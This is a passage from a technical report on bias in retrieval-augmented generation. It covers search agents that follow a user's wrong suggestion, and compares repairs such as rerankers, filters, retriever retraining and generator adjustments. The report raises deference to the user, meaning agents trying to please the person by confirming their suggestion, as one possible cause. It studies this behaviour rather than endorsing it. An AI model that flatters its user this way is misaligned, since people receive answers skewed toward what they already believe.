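Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, but they nearly always opened it when it appeared. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in two-thirds of trials and then gave the wrong answer almost half the time. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next therefore have faults in document selection, while MiniMax's main fault is in evidence weighting or final synthesis. A test with fixed documents could distinguish weighting faults from synthesis faults.

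Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 also lost accuracy while opening about as much counter-evidence as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The fourth column is less reliable than the others because it covers only trials in which the model opened counter-evidence, and the suggestion changed which trials met that condition. Luna's rate, for example, comes from 151 trials without the suggestion and 41 with it.

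The way the search tool matched words may explain much of what happened to Luna and Sol. When the user suggested a name, the share of Luna's queries that contained it rose from 14 to 79 percent, and Sol's rose from 15 to 68 percent. A keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. These queries may reflect a bias toward confirming the suggestion, or they may have been the obvious way to check it, using a tool that returned evidence for only one side. An investigator can run the same queries through a different retriever to find out how much the tool contributed.

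### Telling agents to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the system prompt while keeping the wrong suggestion. The first told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: correct | Read both: opened | Read both: correct |
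|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

"Opened" refers to counter-evidence and "correct" to the final answer.

For Luna and Sol, searching against the hypothesis helped about twice as much as reading both sides. This makes sense because an instruction to read a source for every candidate can't help much if the search never returned a second candidate.

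The result for Qwen3-Next is harder to explain. Its main fault was not opening counter-evidence, so the instruction to read both sides should have helped, but it barely did. Knowing the stage where bias enters therefore doesn't guarantee that the obvious instruction will work.

GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points while opening almost no additional counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents it was already reading. MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because once it leaned towards the correct answer, the instruction led it to look for evidence against that answer, which each world contained. An audit that counted only how often agents open opposing sources would have recorded an improvement for MiniMax M2.5. These trials covered only six models, and Xiao and Yu call them exploratory.

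### Bias or deference to the user

A model that follows a user's suggestion may be seeking confirmation, trusting the user or trying to please them. Xiao and Yu can't separate these explanations. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, which fits all three. Asking models to state their own hypothesis before searching didn't detectably reduce any model's accuracy, but the names were fictional, so the models had no real opinion to defend.

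*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show confirmation bias when no user has given an opinion. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, and learns whether they fit. The quickest way to expose a wrong guess is often to try numbers that it rules out. All 11 model configurations tried such numbers less often than numbers that fitted their guess, with 0.14 to 0.72 contradicting tests for each confirming one. Telling the models to consider the opposite raised their average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

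So models can favour confirming tests even when there is no user to please. That doesn't show that the same habit drove Luna's searches, because a number game involves no search engine or documents.

An investigator can test whether the agent is deferring to the user by changing who holds the opinion. In one version, the user says they believe raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In the other, the user attributes this belief to a colleague and says they doubt it. Both versions contain the same key words, so a keyword search would be equally likely to pick up those words from either one. If the agent searches for job losses only in the first version, it is probably following the user. If it does so in both, deference is a poor explanation, and the investigator can replace the retriever to see whether the words in the query are responsible.

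The test needs real papers as well. Half of Xiao and Yu's documents had no more than about 18 words, so a model that opened one received all of it. A model that opens a 50-page paper on the minimum wage may receive only part of it, or may miss a table that contradicts the abstract. The fictional questions also had one correct answer, which a disputed question may not have. For the wage question, the investigator should compare the lean of the results, the opened text and the answer with that of the candidate pool at each stage, and run the test with suggestions in both directions.

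## Choose a fix for the stage at fault and test it

Once investigators find the stage where bias enters, they can choose a fix for it. They then need to test the fix on both that stage and the finished answers, because the answers can get worse even when the stage improves.

### From finding to remedy

| Finding | Remedy | Retest of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| The index is one-sided compared with the candidate pool | Add the missing documents | Compare the two averages again |
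| The rewritten query favours one side | Search with the user's own words, or search once for each side and merge the results | Average the results of the old and new queries at several cut-offs |
| The ranking favours one side | Rerank to a chosen balance, or retrain the retriever | Score the documents that reach the context for lean and relevance |
| The agent leaves opposing pages unopened | Instruct it to open them, or open them automatically | Count how often it opens opposing pages |
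| One side's papers have more influence than their quality justifies | Hide irrelevant labels, change the rule for trusting documents, or change the generator | Repeat the matched edits and measure influence |
| The conclusion misrepresents the documents | Change the instructions or the generator | Repeat the test with graded sets of documents |
| Citations don't match the documents used | Check each citation and replace those that fail | Repeat the planting and removal tests |

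Every row uses the same test of the whole answer. The investigator runs the complete system on questions they didn't use to design the repair, and scores the answers for lean, accuracy and refusals. A repair that only improves citations shouldn't change an answer's lean, so if the lean shifts, the repair has changed something else too.

### Why a repair can make an answer worse

Suppose a retriever picks documents that average −0.3, and the generator adds +0.3. If the generator's sensitivity to the documents is 1, the answers average 0. An engineer then replaces the retriever with a neutral one. The documents now average 0, so the new retriever passes its own test, but the answers average +0.3. Neutralising only the generator would leave the answers at −0.3. Either repair alone would therefore bias the answers, while making both would keep them at 0.

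In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove a similar result for automated decisions. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and an employer's advertising program bids to reach each with probability 0.5. A grocery service bids for one with probability 0.6 and for the other with probability 0.2, and it outbids the employer whenever both want the same person. The two people's chances of seeing the job advertisement are then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento also show that designers can sometimes combine unfair parts into a fair system. They conclude that testing the parts separately is not enough to tell whether the whole system is fair. Their proofs don't establish how often this happens in retrieval-augmented systems.

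In the earlier worked example, the two biases reinforce each other, so each repair helps. The original system's answers score +1.0. Balanced retrieval alone lowers the score to +0.2 and a neutral generator alone lowers it to +0.5, so retrieval is the better place to start. But an investigator who checked only the new document list would miss the remaining +0.2.

### Reranking to a chosen balance

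A reranker can change the balance of the documents without any retraining of the retriever. Zhao and colleagues built one called FARO (Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization) on their fitted line, which predicts the lean of the answers from the lean of the document at each position. FARO searches for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean between −0.1 and +0.1. It starts from the 20 documents most similar to each question and scores document *i* at position *p* as

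*Rel*<sub>*i*</sub> − (*μ* / |*Q*|) · *w*<sub>*p*</sub> · *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *Rel*<sub>*i*</sub> is the document's similarity to the question, |*Q*| is the number of questions, *w*<sub>*p*</sub> is the generator's sensitivity to that position, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 or −1 depending on the document's side. The number *μ* sets the direction and strength of the correction. With 200 questions, *μ* = −10 and a sensitivity of 0.4, a conservative document gains 0.02 and a liberal one loses 0.02. A correction of this size changes the selection only when documents are about equally relevant. FARO tries 81 values of *μ* and keeps the most relevant selection that meets the limit.

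These are the results with three documents in the context:

| Generator | Political lean | Relevance kept | Gender lean | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 → −0.06 | 0.995 | −0.76 → −0.08 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 → −0.14 | 1.000 | −0.47 → −0.10 | 0.848 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36 → +0.04 | 0.910 | −0.62 → −0.04 | 0.852 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 → +0.05 | 0.809 | −0.65 → −0.08 | 0.836 |

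A relevance of 1 means that the system read the three most similar candidates, and 0 means the three least similar. The questions had no correct answers, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't measure whether the repairs reduced accuracy. The gender repairs generally reduced relevance more because the collection had fewer biographies of women.

The actual answers met the limit of 0.1 in 17 of the 24 combinations of generator, bias and number of documents. Gemma's political answers missed it every time. Their relevance of 1.000 suggests that FARO kept the most similar documents, at most changing their order, because the line had wrongly predicted that the answers would already meet the limit. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma is unaffected by a better balance of documents.

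Gemma also refused 26.5 percent of the political questions before the repair. Zhao and colleagues give refusal rates for the original systems but not for the repaired ones, so extra refusals could explain part of the improvement.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule. A classifier labels 20 candidate documents, and the system gives the language model two that support the claim, two that oppose it and one that is neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. In tests with planted one-sided documents, this moved the average stance 0.106 to 0.350 closer to 0. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight conditions, and the other two had the fewest planted documents. Classification added about 1.5 percent to the median generation time on a GPU and 16 percent on a CPU.

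The fixed quota is appropriate only if the target is 0. In the earlier example of 20 papers on the minimum wage, 12 supported the claim about job losses, 4 opposed it and 4 were neutral, for an average of +0.4. The two-two-one rule would change this average to 0, while selecting three supporting papers, one opposing and one neutral would keep it at +0.4. The two-two-one rule also can't help if the candidates cover only one side.

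### One correction for every topic

FARO's limit applies to the average over all questions, so a system could meet it by leaning left on half the topics and right on the rest. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found this kind of cancellation with gender. They asked the system which of two people, a man and a woman, fitted a description that both of them fitted. They measured the gap as the share of questions where the system named only the man, minus the share where it named only the woman. Over five topics the average gap was −0.0004, but the average absolute gap was 0.0175. The system favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers, for example, and women on questions about human rights.

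Park and colleagues trained a separate reranker for each of nine topics:

1. They measured which gender the system favoured on the topic.
2. They gave the generator one retrieved document at a time and sampled five replies to see which person the document led it to name.
3. They trained the reranker to prefer documents that led the generator to name the person from the disfavoured group.
4. They penalised large changes to the original relevance scores.

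This reduced the average size of the gaps from 0.0169 to 0.0083 on one dataset and from 0.0156 to 0.0094 on another, and accuracy rose by 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. A single reranker for all nine topics left the average size on the first dataset at 0.0175. Applying one direction of correction to every topic more than doubled the gap for actors and filmmakers, from +0.0211 to +0.0495.

Balancing the number of documents about men and women also had mixed results, increasing the average gap to 0.0193 on the first dataset and reducing it to 0.0112 on the second. Park and colleagues suggest that on the first dataset, balancing mostly swapped in documents about people who weren't candidates. A balanced list can therefore pass a test of document selection without containing anything that helps the generator compare the two people.

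Before the repair, the largest gap on any topic was only about five questions in a hundred, so the method has not yet been shown to repair a skew as large as those in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Filtering documents or retraining the retriever

*The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two repairs for systems that repeat stereotypes. In FairFilter, the generator first reads each retrieved document and rejects any that could introduce bias. It then rechecks the rejected documents and restores any essential to the question. FairFT leaves the generator unchanged and retrains the retriever. For training questions with a known unbiased answer, the researchers measure how probable each document makes that answer, and train the retriever to rank the documents by that probability.

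The table shows how often each model agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements when given web pages retrieved with the Contriever embedder. The last column shows the share of ordinary factual questions each model answered correctly before and after filtering.

| Model | No documents | With documents | FairFilter | FairFT | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% | 4.4% | 24.2% | 11.9% → 11.3% |
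| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 37.5% | 19.7% → 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 22.0% | 21.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% → 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 31.0% → 31.2% |

For FairFT, Zhang and colleagues trained the retriever on the outputs of Llama 3.2 1B and then used it with every model.

Retrieval usually increased agreement with stereotypes in models of up to 8 billion parameters and reduced it in larger ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size largely determines the effect. The three Llama models fit this pattern, but the other models differ in developer and training as well as size. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of retriever matters little, but Llama 1B is a large exception in their results. It agreed with 16.7 percent of the statements when BM25 supplied Wikipedia passages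 and 43.1 percent when Contriever did.

FairFilter nearly eliminated the harm from retrieval in the smaller Llama models but made Mistral and GPT-4o mini worse. One possible reason is that the filter relies on the same model it is meant to fix, so a model that misses a stereotype when answering may also miss it when filtering. An investigator can check this by having people label a sample of the documents the filter kept and rejected.

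Neither repair transfers easily to the minimum wage question. A sound paper that finds job losses isn't biased in itself, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would keep every paper in a one-sided set. FairFT needs a known unbiased answer for training, and economists don't agree on one. Removing every biased document may not be enough either. Park and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers did this and retrieval still biased a fair generator.

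### Correcting the generator

*Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) controls the ranking and the output together, without retraining either component. A reranker first builds a list that stays close to a target mix of groups at every cut-off. The system then measures the list's remaining skew and adjusts the generator's scores for the possible answers to compensate. The adjustments are small and mainly affect close decisions.

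Suppose a generator that sorts people by occupation gives "surgeon" 52 percent and "nurse" 48 percent for one person. Lowering the log-odds of "surgeon" by 0.2 brings it to 47 percent and changes the answer to "nurse". The same adjustment would lower 95 percent only to about 94. Haque and colleagues report that, on an occupation task, this method had the lowest disparity of those they compared and largely preserved accuracy. It suits tasks with a fixed set of options, whose scores an engineer can adjust, but not open-ended tasks such as writing an essay on the minimum wage. The correction is also calculated from skew in the documents, so it's unclear how well it would work for a generator that is biased even when its documents are balanced.

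*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses faults in weighting with a system called BRIDGE. For each question, BRIDGE assigns a percentage to the documents and the rest to the model's memory, based on how far each should be trusted. If the documents get 70 percent and BRIDGE splits the question into ten smaller ones, seven go to the retriever and three to the model's memory. BRIDGE then compares the results and either combines both sources, relies on one or declines to answer.

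The system was 5 to 15 percent more accurate than other methods on questions where the documents, the model's memory or both could be wrong. Because those questions had correct answers, the system could be trained on when to trust each source. For a disputed question, someone would first have to decide which source deserved more trust. Steering the model's internal state is another option for fixing weighting faults, but the results so far come mostly from small models and short answers.

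### The cost in accuracy

Studies disagree on whether fairer retrieval makes answers worse. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs* that more varied retrieval in a clinical system reduced demographic bias but lowered accuracy, and they added a setting to control the trade-off. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) reports that fairer rankings often maintained or improved answer quality across seven tasks. It defines fairness as equal exposure for relevant documents, so it doesn't test the balance between two sides of a dispute.

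The loss of relevance also depends on the generator. Kim and colleagues measured how relevant the first result was with each of their reverse-leaning embedders. The original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that cancelled gender bias scored between 0.519 and 0.528, while those that cancelled political bias ranged from 0.481 for Llama 8B to 0.526 for Gemma 27B.

A fix may also seem to have no drawback because its designers limited the loss of accuracy in advance. Park and colleagues rejected any setting that lowered a topic's accuracy by more than half a percentage point on their validation questions. With a different reranker, this limit left the gap for actors and filmmakers almost unchanged, at +0.0308 instead of +0.0317. A retest should therefore report both accuracy and the remaining gap.

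### Offsetting one bias with another

Kim and colleagues argue that a retriever should be biased in the opposite direction from the generator when this balances the answers. Their 109-million-parameter embedder could cancel the political bias of a system with a 405-billion-parameter generator. Retraining the embedder takes far less computing power than retraining the generator, and it leaves the generator's writing ability intact.

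The same approach could finish the repair in the worked example. The actual generator's score rises from +0.2 to +1.0 as the average of its documents rises from 0 to +0.5. If the relationship is linear, documents that average −0.125 would bring its score to 0. In a list of 16 papers, that means seven supporting the claim about job losses and nine opposing it.

Offsetting a model's bias with a biased embedder can hide evidence from the reader. The embedder that cancelled Mistral's political lean scored +0.53 itself. If every document took a side, about 77 percent of the documents it ranked first would be conservative. A user who opened the sources behind a balanced set of answers would then find mostly conservative documents.

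The offset also ties the retriever to one generator. Suppose a company switches from Mistral to Llama 405B but keeps the embedder that balanced Mistral. With the sensitivity and intercept estimated earlier from Kim and colleagues' results, the new system would score 1.00 × 0.53 − 0.04 = +0.49. Llama 405B scored −0.47 with the original embedder, so the offset would turn a liberal skew into a conservative one of about the same size. A neutral embedder would give a score of −0.04. Park and colleagues' results show a similar problem within one model family. On actors and filmmakers, the unrepaired system favoured men with Llama 3 8B (+0.0211) and women with the 70B version (−0.0176), so a correction designed for the smaller model would probably increase the larger one's bias.

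Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the right embedder before deployment. An engineer would have to build a set of test questions and try several embedders. In their experiments, the offset held when the balance of the document collection changed slightly.

The main reply to these objections is that users receive the answer, and a neutral document list is little help to someone who reads a skewed summary of it. This argument is good when a product shows only the answer and keeps the same generator. It is weaker when a search product shows its sources, because users receive those too. It then makes more sense to balance the documents and repair the generator separately, with an offset as a temporary measure.

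### Does the repair have to match the fault?

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest support for matching the fix to the stage at fault, because they introduced the fault themselves by adding one-sided documents to the collection. Controlling which documents reached the generator removed most of the resulting skew. Their complete method also included an instruction to the generator, so the rebalanced documents may not account for the whole reduction.

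Other results show that a repair can work at a different stage from the fault. In Park and colleagues' first dataset, the retrieved documents were more likely to include the woman's article than the man's on eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four, so part of the skew must have come from the generator. Changing only the reranker still halved the average gap, while a method that adjusted the generator's word probabilities to discourage gender bias left it at 0.0174. A fix that seems to match the fault can also fail, as in Xiao and Yu's trials with search agents, where the instruction that seemed to fit one model's fault barely helped.

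None of these studies planted a known fault at each stage and tried the same repairs on every fault, which would be the direct test. For now, a diagnosis is a good guide to which repair to try first, but only a test of the whole system can show whether that repair works.

### Retesting after a change

A fix that works today may fail after an update to the embedder, generator or document collection. In *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira et al. (2026) point out that developers validated several new retrieval designs only for relevance. None of those designs came with a fairness regression test, which would rerun earlier checks to see whether a change had introduced bias.

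In a metamorphic test, the tester changes a query in a way that shouldn't affect the result and checks whether the result changes. For example, "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" and "Does raising the minimum wage lower employment?" should retrieve documents with about the same lean. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. However, a retriever that returned the same one-sided list for both questions would pass, so the tester still has to compare the list with the candidate pool.

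The retest also needs enough questions. With separate sets of 200 questions before and after the repair, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.1, so an apparent improvement of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 800 questions in each set, it falls to 0.05. Using the same questions before and after the repair usually reduces it further, because differences between the questions largely cancel out.
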